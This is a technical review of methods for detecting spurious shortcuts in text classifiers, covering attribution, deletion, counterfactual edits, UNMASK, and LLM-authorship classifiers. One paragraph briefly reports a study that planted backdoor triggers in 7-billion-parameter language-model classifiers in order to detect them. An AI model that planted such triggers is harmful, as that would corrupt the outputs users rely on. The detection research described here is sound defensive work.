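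LIME's results depend on how many altered versions of the text it uses. For a single token in the toxicity data, 100 versions gave a precision of 0.67 and 1,000 gave 0.98, while 3,000 added little. LIME's main weakness is with combinations of tokens in long texts. For the token in context in IMDB reviews, the mean rank was 2 for the length of the gradient, 97 for LIME and 109 for integrated gradients with a mask baseline. LIME and integrated gradients often ranked one token of the pair near the top and the other far down, so an auditor would see only half of the rule.

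Bastings and colleagues therefore recommend the length of the gradient for checking whether a BERT classifier relies on a simple combination of tokens. The length has no sign, so it doesn't show which label a token supports, but an auditor can find that out by counting the labels of the training examples that contain the token.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the near-perfect scores. Each result comes from a single training run, and the planted tokens were new to BERT's vocabulary, so their embeddings carried no meaning from pretraining. An artefact such as "Thursday" or an actor's name already has a meaning for the model and may be harder to separate from the other words.

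### A different ranking on an LSTM

Bastings and colleagues repeated the tests on an LSTM, and the order of the methods changed. These are the SST-2 results:

| Method | BERT, single | LSTM, single | BERT, ordered | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| integrated gradients, logit, zero baseline | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
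| gradient times input | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

Gradient times input goes from among the worst methods with BERT to the best with the LSTM. The length of the gradient finds only about half of each pair with the LSTM, and its precision for a single token on the toxicity data is 0.37. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this explanation.

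How well an attribution method finds one type of shortcut does not predict how well it finds another, even on the same model. For an LSTM trained on IMDB reviews, gradient times input always finds the planted token when the shortcut is a single token, but its precision is 0.35 when the shortcut is a token in context.

### Why averaging a gradient can fail

Pezeshkpour and colleagues had earlier reported much worse results for attribution on BERT. In 30% of the SST-2 training reviews, they added "dragon" if the review was positive and "lizard" if it was negative. The planted word got the top score in only 12.1% of cases with gradients and 13.5% with integrated gradients. Bastings and colleagues blame these results on Pezeshkpour and colleagues' decision to score each token by averaging the numbers in its vector instead of taking the vector's length.

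Layer normalisation explains why averaging is a poor choice for BERT. Suppose *g₁* to *g₇₆₈* are the gradient values for one token. Adding a small amount *c* to all 768 numbers in its embedding should change the output by about

*c* × (*g₁* + *g₂* + … + *g₇₆₈*)

Adding the same constant to every value in a token's embedding changes only the embedding's mean, which layer normalisation subtracts, so the output stays the same. The gradient values must therefore add up to zero, and their average is zero apart from rounding error, however much the model relies on the token. The length of the gradient doesn't have this problem, because squaring the values stops positive and negative ones from cancelling.

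The results of Bastings and colleagues fit this explanation. Their classifiers have two labels, so the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit multiplied by the same positive number for every token, and both should rank the tokens identically. They do when tokens are ranked by the length of the gradient, but for BERT's averaged gradient, precision on a single token in SST-2 is 0.43 with the probability and 0.41 with the logit. Rounding errors tend to be larger where gradients are larger, which would also explain why the average finds the planted token more often than chance.

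Averaging explains only part of the 12.1%, since Bastings and colleagues got 0.41 with the same kind of average. It may not explain the 13.5% at all. If Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the products that integrated gradients calculates, each score is the usual sum divided by 768, and the ranking stays the same. They also planted ordinary words, and they report no check that the classifier relied on them. If the classifier often relied on the sentiment words instead, a low score for "dragon" would have been correct.

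This also casts doubt on the best result in that experiment, 99% for similarity search combined with logistic regression. The regression compares the most similar training texts with the least similar ones. These two groups will mostly have opposite labels, so "dragon" would stand out even if the classifier ignored it.

### Artefacts that the user does not know about

In all these tests, the researchers knew which tokens to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. The planted artefacts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, each added to one class.

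They confirmed that a model relied on an artefact by adding it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. A model counted as affected if it reassigned more than 85% of these images to the artefact's class, and as clean if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every artefact and class. They then compared attribution maps using a measure of visual similarity, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high. The table shows the results for integrated gradients with the hospital tag. The ideal map highlights only the tag.

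| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| affected model on a tagged image, and the ideal map | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| clean model on a tagged image, and the ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| affected and clean model on the same untagged image | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The second row shows the false alarms. In the dog photographs, integrated gradients highlights the tag almost as strongly when the model ignores it as when the model relies on it. Someone who saw only the map from the model that ignores the tag could easily conclude that the model was faulty. Plain gradients and two other attribution methods had the same problem. None of the four methods reliably revealed when a model relied on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew that it did.

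The third row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. But they also say that high similarity would be the bad sign, and the similarity here is only 0.35, so the two models' maps did differ. The maps of two clean models trained separately might differ just as much, and a user normally has only one model and doesn't know what its map should look like.

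They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group saw attribution maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for several noisy copies of an image. A second group saw influential training images, and a third saw only the predictions. The fourth saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much a model relies on concepts that the user names. The table shows the median ratings for affected models.

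| What participants saw | Not warned about artefacts | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people less confident, but without a warning no group clearly rejected the affected models. Among people who had been warned, only the TCAV group clearly rejected them. The study did not test integrated gradients, so people could respond differently to that method.

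### What carries over from images to text

Tests of text classifiers also need examples that contain the artefact. Adebayo and colleagues advise users to calculate attributions on inputs with the suspected artefact, and for the class that it indicates. This is easier with text, because an auditor who scores the whole dataset automatically includes the texts with the artefact. A ranked list of words can also reveal a header that nobody suspected, as the lists of Rönnqvist and colleagues did with "lyricsmode".

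The blurred background corresponds to text artefacts such as length or word overlap, which lists of words also miss. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) plants some shortcuts of this kind, based on style and on concepts, alongside simpler ones based on words. The simplest adds "honestly" to positive reviews, and a harder version alternates between synonyms such as "honestly" and "frankly speaking". Precision at *k* needs a list of correct tokens, so it can score the "honestly" shortcut but not one based on writing style.

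How common false alarms are in text is less certain, because the similarity measure compares pictures. But they are possible with integrated gradients, because a token far from the baseline can get a high score even if its gradient is small. Bastings and colleagues scored only models that used the shortcut, so their precision figures don't measure false alarms. Their protocol could, because it also trains a model without the shortcut. If the planted token also scores high in that model, a high score is weak evidence of reliance.

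### Explainer divergence scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute part of Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion. They argue that explanations contain plenty of information about unknown artefacts, but that people can't see it. To measure this information, they replace the human user with a second classifier:

1. Train 100 models on images with a planted artefact and 100 on images without it.
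2. Use 70 models from each group to produce attribution maps, and train a classifier to predict from one map whether its model is affected.
3. Test the classifier on maps from the remaining 60 models.

The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy. A score of 0.5 means the classifier found nothing useful in the maps. The table shows scores for integrated gradients on two sets of simple computer-generated shapes. The last two columns cover only images that neither contain the artefact nor belong to the class it indicates.

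| Artefact | dSprites, all images | 3dshapes, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small square | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| stripe | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| noise | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier identifies affected models almost perfectly, even from maps of images that have nothing to do with the artefact. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see nothing suspicious in those maps. Using many models in each group also rules out that the maps differ only because of chance in training.

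They also criticise the similarity measure, which gives a perfect explanation a score of 1. In a small test, they replaced the attribution maps with pure noise, which still scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map, while the explainer divergence score was 0.51. The similarity measure seems to depend heavily on the images, because Adebayo and colleagues found values below 0.005 for unrelated natural images in their own tests. The criticism therefore does not show that Adebayo and colleagues' figures are wrong.

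The reply is weaker as a defence of using attribution in audits. The second classifier learned from 70 models with the same artefact it later had to detect, so the artefact was unknown only in the sense that nobody had described it in words. An auditor with one suspicious model has no such collection, and would need to know what to plant in order to build one. The scores do show that the attributions contain information about the artefact, but a usable check would require a classifier that also recognises artefacts absent from its training data.

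### Weaker shortcuts and language models

Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and the LSTM, which were already old models, with unusually strong shortcuts. The shortcut token always indicated the correct label and appeared in about a sixth of the training texts. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted weaker shortcuts in the training data for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They prompted it to classify film reviews by answering "A" for negative and "B" for positive.

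The shortcuts were the names of real actors in IMDB reviews. One actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. When the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, replacing the original actor's name in a test review with the one linked to the opposite label lowered accuracy from 84% to 54% on positive reviews and from 70% to 33% on negative ones. At 1%, the model misclassified every review altered this way. Even a name that appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points.

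Eshuijs and colleagues compared attribution methods using two versions of each of 1,000 positive reviews, one with the name of the actor from the negative reviews and one with a random name. They measured how well each method's scores separated the shortcut name from the random one. This partly tests for false alarms, because a method that gives every name a high score does badly. LIME separated the names better than integrated gradients at every shortcut frequency. This agrees with the BERT results, although this comparison did not include the length of the gradient.

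Their own method, head-based token attribution, did about as well as LIME and left a wider gap between the two groups of scores. It selects the attention heads that most affect the difference between the logits for "A" and "B", then calculates

score of token *i* = Σ (attention to token *i*) × (label information in token *i*)

where the sum runs over the selected heads. The label information is how far the head would shift the difference between the two logits if it attended only to that token. If a head has an attention of 0.5 to a name that would shift the difference by 4, the name gets 2 from that head. The calculation needs one run of the model per text, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

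Eshuijs and colleagues then switched off the selected heads. The average loss of accuracy from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on the original reviews hardly changed. This is good evidence that the method had found components the model used. However, they tested the method only on names, and they warn that it could mislead when a model stores its conclusion about a whole sentence at the final full stop, because the full stop would then get the high score.

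Planting also works in much larger models. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) planted trigger words and phrases in classifiers based on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, open language models with about seven billion parameters. In its main experiments, the trigger produced the intended label at least 98.7% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary texts ranged from 84.0% to 96.8%. The study is about detecting deliberate attacks, and its baselines are existing methods that look for unlikely tokens, test whether the label survives edits, or check the model's written reasoning against its answer.

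The BERT figures are a poor guide to which attribution method suits a model of this kind, since the ranking of methods changed between BERT and an LSTM. A developer can compare the methods directly by planting a shortcut in a copy of the training data and retraining the classifier on it. The shortcut should resemble the suspected artefact, so if that is a signature, the developer should plant several ordinary words that occur together rather than one invented token. The best candidate for auditing the real classifier is the method that ranks the planted words highest in the retrained model but does not also rank them high in a model trained on the original data.

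## Testing reliance by changing the text

A ranked word list is a hypothesis about what a classifier relies on. An auditor can test it by changing a suspected word, running the classifier again and comparing the two outputs. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" as positive, and the auditor suspects that it relies on the director's name. The table lists the possible tests of this suspicion, from weakest to strongest.

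| Test | Example | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| delete the word | "new film is brilliant" | the text may be ungrammatical |
| mask the word | a mask token in place of "Spielberg's" | the classifier may never have seen mask tokens in training |
| swap the word | "Smith's new film is brilliant" | the new word may have an effect of its own |
| counterfactual edit | "This new film is brilliant" | the editor may change other features too |
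| retrain without the feature | a new classifier trained on reviews without directors' names | the new classifier may learn a different artefact |

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two deletion-based measures of faithfulness. Let *r* be the set of words that an explanation highlights, and *p* the probability of the label that the classifier predicts for the full text. Then

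comprehensiveness = *p*(text) − *p*(text without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(text) − *p*(*r* alone)

Suppose a newsgroup classifier gives a post a 0.95 probability of "atheism". The probability falls to 0.35 when the header words are removed, and to 0.90 when only the header words are kept. Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency both suggest that the prediction depends on the header.

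When a method scores every token, DeYoung and colleagues remove or keep the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. They also calculate both measures for random scores. The table shows results for a BERT-based classifier on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the words that justify each label.

| Source of the scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
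|---|---|---|
| attention | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| gradient | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| random | 0.081 | 0.487 |

Attention does worse than random scores on sufficiency. The random row is also needed to compare datasets, because keeping only random words lowers the predicted probability by 0.487 here but by 0.122 on FEVER. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) similarly caution that a masking-based score can rank explanation methods on one model but does not establish absolute faithfulness.

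### Unnatural inputs

Removing words can produce texts unlike any in the training data, and the classifier's output on such texts may be arbitrary. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the extreme example of a BERT model trained to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which the model never saw during this training. Its output for that token depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random initial weights, and so does the importance score of every word.

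Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens by applying each to the same random tokens and measuring how much accuracy fell. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or blocked attention to the removed tokens. It fell more when they deleted the tokens, set their embeddings to zero or averaged over replacements from a language model. For BERT on SST-2, setting embeddings to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token.

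One remedy is to add a damaged copy of each text to the training data, with most of its tokens removed and its label unchanged. This lowered ordinary test accuracy by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes a model that supports masking. Neither remedy helps an auditor who has to test a finished classifier, because retraining produces a different classifier.

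Training on damaged texts also changed the faithfulness scores. On BoolQ, Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words for each text and kept the set with the best score. Comprehensiveness was then 55.8 points for ordinary classifiers and 31.6 for those trained on damaged texts. Part of a high score can therefore come from finding a deletion that confuses the classifier.

The problem is smaller when an auditor removes only one word. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found that deleting a single token lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.5 points on film-review sentences, 4.9 on e-SNLI and 1.1 on longer reading-comprehension texts. Deleting about half the tokens, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Since a classifier can use one header word in place of another, an auditor who suspects a header should also delete the whole header at once.

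### Swapping words

Swapping a word for another keeps the sentence intact if the new word fits. One approach uses a language model to generate likely replacements and averages the classifier's output over them. Pham and colleagues found this approach seriously flawed because the language model often puts the original word back. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when that word is missing. The average output is then almost the same as the original, so "hot" scores close to zero however much the classifier relies on it. The score stayed near zero even after the researchers randomised the classifier's last layer.

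Their experiments also show why an auditor should not test a word list with the same operation that produced it. They scored words once by deleting them and once by replacing them with words predicted by BERT. They then measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell as the top-scoring words were removed, using a measure on which lower numbers are better.

| How the words were scored | Test by deletion, SST-2 | Test by replacement, SST-2 |
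|---|---|---|
| deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 |
| replacement | 0.473 | 0.492 |

Each method wins the test that resembles it. Comprehensiveness has the same bias in principle, so it favours scores that come from deletion.

It is safer to draw the replacement from a list that excludes the suspected word, such as a list of other directors' names. Any one replacement may have an effect of its own, so the auditor should try several and average the results. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes a similar approach to attribution that averages over baselines sampled from a background distribution.

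The auditor also has to know what the correct label is after the swap. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two properties of a feature:

- Probability of necessity: the chance that the correct label changes when a random word that fits the context replaces the feature.
- Probability of sufficiency: the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label produces the label in question.

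A director's name is low on both necessity and sufficiency, so any change in the output after a swap is a fault. The word "not" is high on necessity and low on sufficiency. The classifier's output should change when an editor removes "not", but it should not predict "contradiction" whenever the word appears. A swap can show that a classifier relies on "not" without showing that it relies on it too much. Eisenstein illustrates the same difference with "pizza" and "amazing".

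To test whether "not" alone is enough to determine the classifier's prediction, the auditor needs texts that contain it but have different correct labels. These texts must also differ in other words, and such differences can greatly affect accuracy. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on sentence pairs that share most of their words but are not entailments. It correctly labelled 93.6% of such pairs from MultiNLI but only 56.2% of those from HANS, which also involve grammar that is rare in MultiNLI.

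### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit adds or removes one feature and rewrites as much of the text as necessary so that it still reads naturally and has the same correct label. If the classifier's output changes, the feature is the likely cause. This is better evidence than deletion provides, because the classifier receives an ordinary sentence.

Some studies use the opposite kind of edit, which changes the label and leaves everything else alone. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDB reviews without unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" in a sports film to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. An LSTM trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on revised ones. Trained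 on both, it scored 81.7% and 92.0%. The LSTM trained only on originals had evidently relied on features the workers left unchanged, such as the film's genre. BERT did better on the revised reviews.

A text can be minimally edited in more than one way. When two workers revised the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% for the longest reviews. Workers may also follow simple habits when editing. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that edits often change only a few of the genuine signals in a text that has several.

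Language models make it easy to edit texts, but they can also alter tone, length or punctuation. *RATE* (2024), which tests reward models (models that score the answers of other language models), therefore rewrites each text twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back. Comparing the two rewrites removes some of the unwanted differences, because both contain the kinds of unintended changes the language model tends to make. A simpler control is to have the same language model paraphrase the text while keeping the suspected feature.

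### Retraining without the feature

The strongest intervention is to remove the feature from all the training texts and train a new classifier. Pham and colleagues deleted the 10% of words with the highest deletion scores in each SST-2 text, retrained BERT and tested it on texts with the same kind of deletion. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6%, compared with 89.2% after random deletions. Unfamiliar inputs cannot explain the difference, because the new classifier was trained on texts with words deleted.

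Retraining without a feature measures how well a classifier can do without it, which may differ from how much the original classifier relied on it. The new classifier may switch to a second artefact, such as an email address in place of a header, and lose no accuracy. A fall in held-out accuracy also doesn't show whether the feature was an artefact or a genuine signal, because both improve accuracy on held-out texts from the same source. Distinguishing them requires texts from another source, like the web pages that Ribeiro and colleagues collected for their newsgroup classifiers.

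### UNMASK: from proposed patterns to edited texts

Ravuru and Srivastava published UNMASK in August 2026. It automates the whole process, including the choice of what to suspect. On MultiNLI it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair.
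2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and GPT-4o repairs the faulty rules. Removing failures and duplicates reduces 625 candidates to 172.
3. A significance test on 70% of the pairs looks for associations between patterns and labels. An association has to hold again on the other 30%.
4. The program ranks the remaining patterns by strength, coverage and precision, and keeps ten that do not overlap too much.
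5. For each pattern, it looks at pairs that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. The pattern goes forward only if the classifier predicts the associated label there more often than when the pattern is absent.
6. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern and keep the label. The Python rule confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without knowing the intended answer.
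7. The pattern counts as exploited if the rewriting lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 points on average, with a *p*-value below 0.01.

The table gives each pattern's odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. For example, if 30 of 40 pairs with a pattern are contradictions, the odds of contradiction are 3. If one third of the pairs without it are contradictions, the odds for those pairs are 0.5, so the odds ratio is 6.

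| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Change in probability, points | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| over half of the words shared | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | yes | yes |
| over 40% of distinct words shared | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | yes | yes |
| hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
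| "never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | yes | yes |
| negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| words like "all" or "no" in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | yes | no |
| "is", "there" or similar in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | yes | no |
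| "and", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | yes | no |
| "always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | no | no |

UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same verdicts for all three random seeds. It did not confirm the pattern with the highest odds ratio on either model. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model relies on it.

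The three patterns that only BERT exploits support this conclusion better than the pattern that failed the test on both models. That pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, more than two of the confirmed patterns did, so the models may well rely on it. The test had only 27 pairs, which was too few to tell. Ravuru and Srivastava put the chance of detecting an effect of the observed size at 34%. That figure matches the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, and at their own threshold of 0.01 the chance would be roughly 15%. About 120 pairs would have raised it to 80%.

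### What the edits change besides the pattern

The published example of an edit concerns temples in Nepal. In the original hypothesis, neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples can be pagodas, because "no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The negation rule matches words on a list that includes "no", "not" and "can't" but omits "cannot", so it counts the negation as removed. A classifier that relies on negation in general would still detect it in the edited version, so the test would underestimate that reliance.

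Other errors make a pattern's contribution look too large. When a text contains several of the patterns, GPT-4o tries to remove them all at once, and in the Nepal example it removed four. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe the change in probability as an upper limit on each pattern's own contribution, although the "cannot" example shows that it can also be too low.

An edit may also change the correct label. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that the original label was still correct for 94, including 45 of the 50 NLI edits. The other five NLI edits were borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely". If a tenth of the edits turned contradictions into neutral pairs, the classifier would be right to lower its probability of contradiction on those. A 70-point drop on them would lower the average by 7 points, as much as the smallest confirmed effects, even if the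 classifier did not rely on an artefact.

RoBERTa's results make this explanation unlikely for some patterns. It was tested on the same edited pairs as BERT, and for "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, its probability hardly changed. If the edits had changed many of the correct labels, RoBERTa's probability should have changed too, since it is the more accurate model.

### The sentiment control

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on sentiment classification, where they expected it to find nothing. On SST-2 and IMDB reviews, it selected groups of sentiment words such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five groups on SST-2 and eight on IMDB occurred often enough to test. BERT did not count as exploiting any of them, and the average changes were −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 on IMDB.

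They explain this by saying that the task measures sentiment words, whereas word overlap is logically independent of entailment. But a classifier should rely on words that indicate the label, so removing them should lower its confidence. In an appendix, they instead suggest that the models have learned to ignore these associations. That is hard to believe of a sentiment classifier, because accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 72.2% when the researchers erased the directions for these features from BERT's embeddings. Erasing directions is a coarser intervention than removing words, but the classifier clearly needed some of the information in those directions.

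The design of the edit offers a simpler explanation. GPT-4o has to remove "excellent" and keep the review positive. In a short sentence such as "an excellent film", it can only do that by expressing praise in another way, for example "a film that gets everything right". The test then measures

change = effect of losing "excellent" + effect of gaining the new praise

If the first effect is −30 points and the second is +30, the result is zero, although the classifier relies on both. The instructions to GPT-4o forbid near-synonyms but also require the label to stay the same, and these requirements conflict in a short text. SST-2 sentences average 19 tokens, while IMDB reviews average 231, so an edit to an IMDB review may need no new praise because the rest of the review already contains enough to keep the prediction unchanged.

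The null result therefore doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment words. It also cannot show that relying on them is legitimate, because that depends on the task and the test measures only the model's response. A more informative test would replace "excellent" with a neutral word such as "recent" and allow the correct label to change. If the probability fell, this would establish that BERT relies on the word, and the auditor would then judge whether that reliance is appropriate.

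### Toxic comments and reward-model data

The results on CivilComments also count against using the test as a filter for legitimacy. UNMASK selected ten patterns, and all ten counted as exploited by both BERT and RoBERTa. These are some of the average changes in BERT's probability of "toxic" after the edits:

| Pattern | Change, points |
|---|---|
| insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | −66.8 |
| names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | −52.1 |
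| terms for sexual orientation | −49.4 |
| religious keywords | −43.0 |
| frequent use of "you" | −39.7 |
| interjections | −24.3 |

Insults produced the largest effect, although they are as genuine a signal of toxicity as "excellent" is of praise. The reviewer judged that 49 of 50 edited comments had kept their label. BERT's likely fault is failing to recognise toxic comments without the usual insults, rather than using insults as a signal. Relying on the names of groups, however, is itself a fault, because mentioning a religion doesn't make a comment toxic.

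The edits usually removed several patterns at once, which inflates some of these figures. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed only the interjections, the effect on BERT was no longer significant.

They then used the nine remaining patterns to retrain BERT's final layer on balanced groups of comments. They divided the test comments into 16 groups, by label and by the demographic group mentioned, and measured the accuracy in each. Retraining raised the lowest group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study had reached a lowest accuracy of 70.1% using groups that people had labelled by hand. Using the ten words with the highest PMI instead of the patterns gave 64.8%. All ten were insults, so the list missed the names of demographic groups. The PMI words did better than UNMASK's patterns, by 69.3% to 66.0%, under a different retraining method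 that trains the main model alongside a simple model of the artefacts.

For the preference data in RewardBench2, Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the discovery and statistical stages. They tested no reward model, so these results show associations but not whether a model relies on them. In the focus subset, answers of more than 300 words had 6.4 times the odds of rejection. In the mathematics subset, answers with the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had 22.7 times the odds of being preferred. The highest odds ratio, 161, was for refusals of requests for personal information. That pattern may be a genuine signal, because refusing such requests is often the safe answer.

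None of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical test in the subset on following precise instructions. The subset may have no surface artefacts, or it may have some that a line of Python cannot express. Ravuru and Srivastava give topic, style and meaning as examples of what their rules miss, so an empty list from UNMASK does not show that a dataset is free of artefacts.

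## How published studies have used these checks

Researchers who build a classifier often use attribution scores, word weights or ablation (removing part of the input) to argue that it relies on genuine content. Some only look at the top-ranked words and find them sensible. Others remove those words or test the classifier on different data, which could show that their claim is wrong.

### Which language model wrote a text

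Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to identify which of several language models wrote an answer. All the models answered the same set of prompts, so the classifiers could not rely on differences in topic. With five chat models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the classifier correctly identified the source of 97.1% of held-out answers, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

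Formatting and stock phrases were the obvious artefacts to check for, so Sun and colleagues altered the answers in several ways and trained a new classifier on each version. The last column covers four base models, which have been trained only to continue text and not to act as assistants.

| Version of the answers | Five chat models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|
| original | 97.1% | 87.3% |
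| punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| the same, with the words shuffled | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| the same, with the letters shuffled | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| formatting only, all other text replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 44.7% |
| guessing | 20% | 25% |

A logistic regression on single words and word pairs scored 85.5% for the chat models. The words and phrases with the largest weights included "certainly", "such as" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude.

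This is good evidence that the models differ in their choice of words. It does not show what the 97.1% classifier relies on, because every figure in the table comes from a newly trained classifier. Words and formatting each give high accuracy alone, so the original classifier could use either or both. Running it on the altered answers would help settle this. Sun and colleagues also conclude that meaning matters more than exact wording, because translating the answers lowers accuracy so little. But a translation also keeps the order of the points and the amount of detail, so meaning may not be the reason.

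Whether formatting counts as an artefact depends on how people will use the classifier. Bold headings are a genuine sign of which model wrote an answer, but a user can ask for plain text. When Sun and colleagues added a request for plain text to the prompts for four smaller models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

They also checked whether something other than the models' style could explain the result. A classifier trained on the smaller models' answers to one collection of prompts scored between 89.9% and 98.9% on answers to three other collections. Classifiers trained to distinguish two sampling settings of a single model scored between 50.0% and 59.6%, where chance is 50%, so differences in settings are unlikely to explain the main result.

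### Punctuation and T5-Sentinel

In *Token Prediction as Implicit Classification to Identify LLM-Generated Text* (2023), Chen, Kang and colleagues built T5-Sentinel, a classifier that labels a text as human-written or as the work of GPT-3.5, PaLM, LLaMA or GPT-2. To test whether it relied on punctuation, they removed punctuation from the test texts and ran the same classifier again.

The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision (what share of the texts given a label should have it) with recall (what share of the texts that should have a label get it). A perfect score is 1.

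| Source of the text | Original | No punctuation | No full stops | No commas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human | 0.886 | 0.493 | 0.661 | 0.784 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.949 | 0.096 | 0.645 | 0.861 |
| PaLM | 0.901 | 0.120 | 0.619 | 0.794 |
| LLaMA | 0.969 | 0.880 | 0.954 | 0.974 |
| GPT-2 | 0.955 | 0.729 | 0.882 | 0.922 |

Chen and colleagues then calculated integrated gradients for five randomly chosen texts, using a padding baseline and 100 points. Some clauses and repeated verbs had high scores, as well as punctuation. They concluded that T5-Sentinel does not rely on unexpected shortcuts, and that it fails without punctuation because removing it disrupts a structure the model has correctly learned.

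The attribution scores support only the weaker claim that the classifier uses more than punctuation. Many words can have high scores even if the classifier fails without full stops, as T5-Sentinel does for three of its five sources. The test set has about 7,400 texts from each of humans, GPT-3.5 and PaLM. If the classifier labelled all of them "human", recall for the human class would be 1 and precision about one third, which gives an F1 of 0.50. The actual human score of 0.493 is close to this, which suggests that the classifier labels most GPT-3.5 and PaLM texts as human when full stops are removed. It seems to recognise these two sources mainly by their punctuation, or by something that punctuation reveals.

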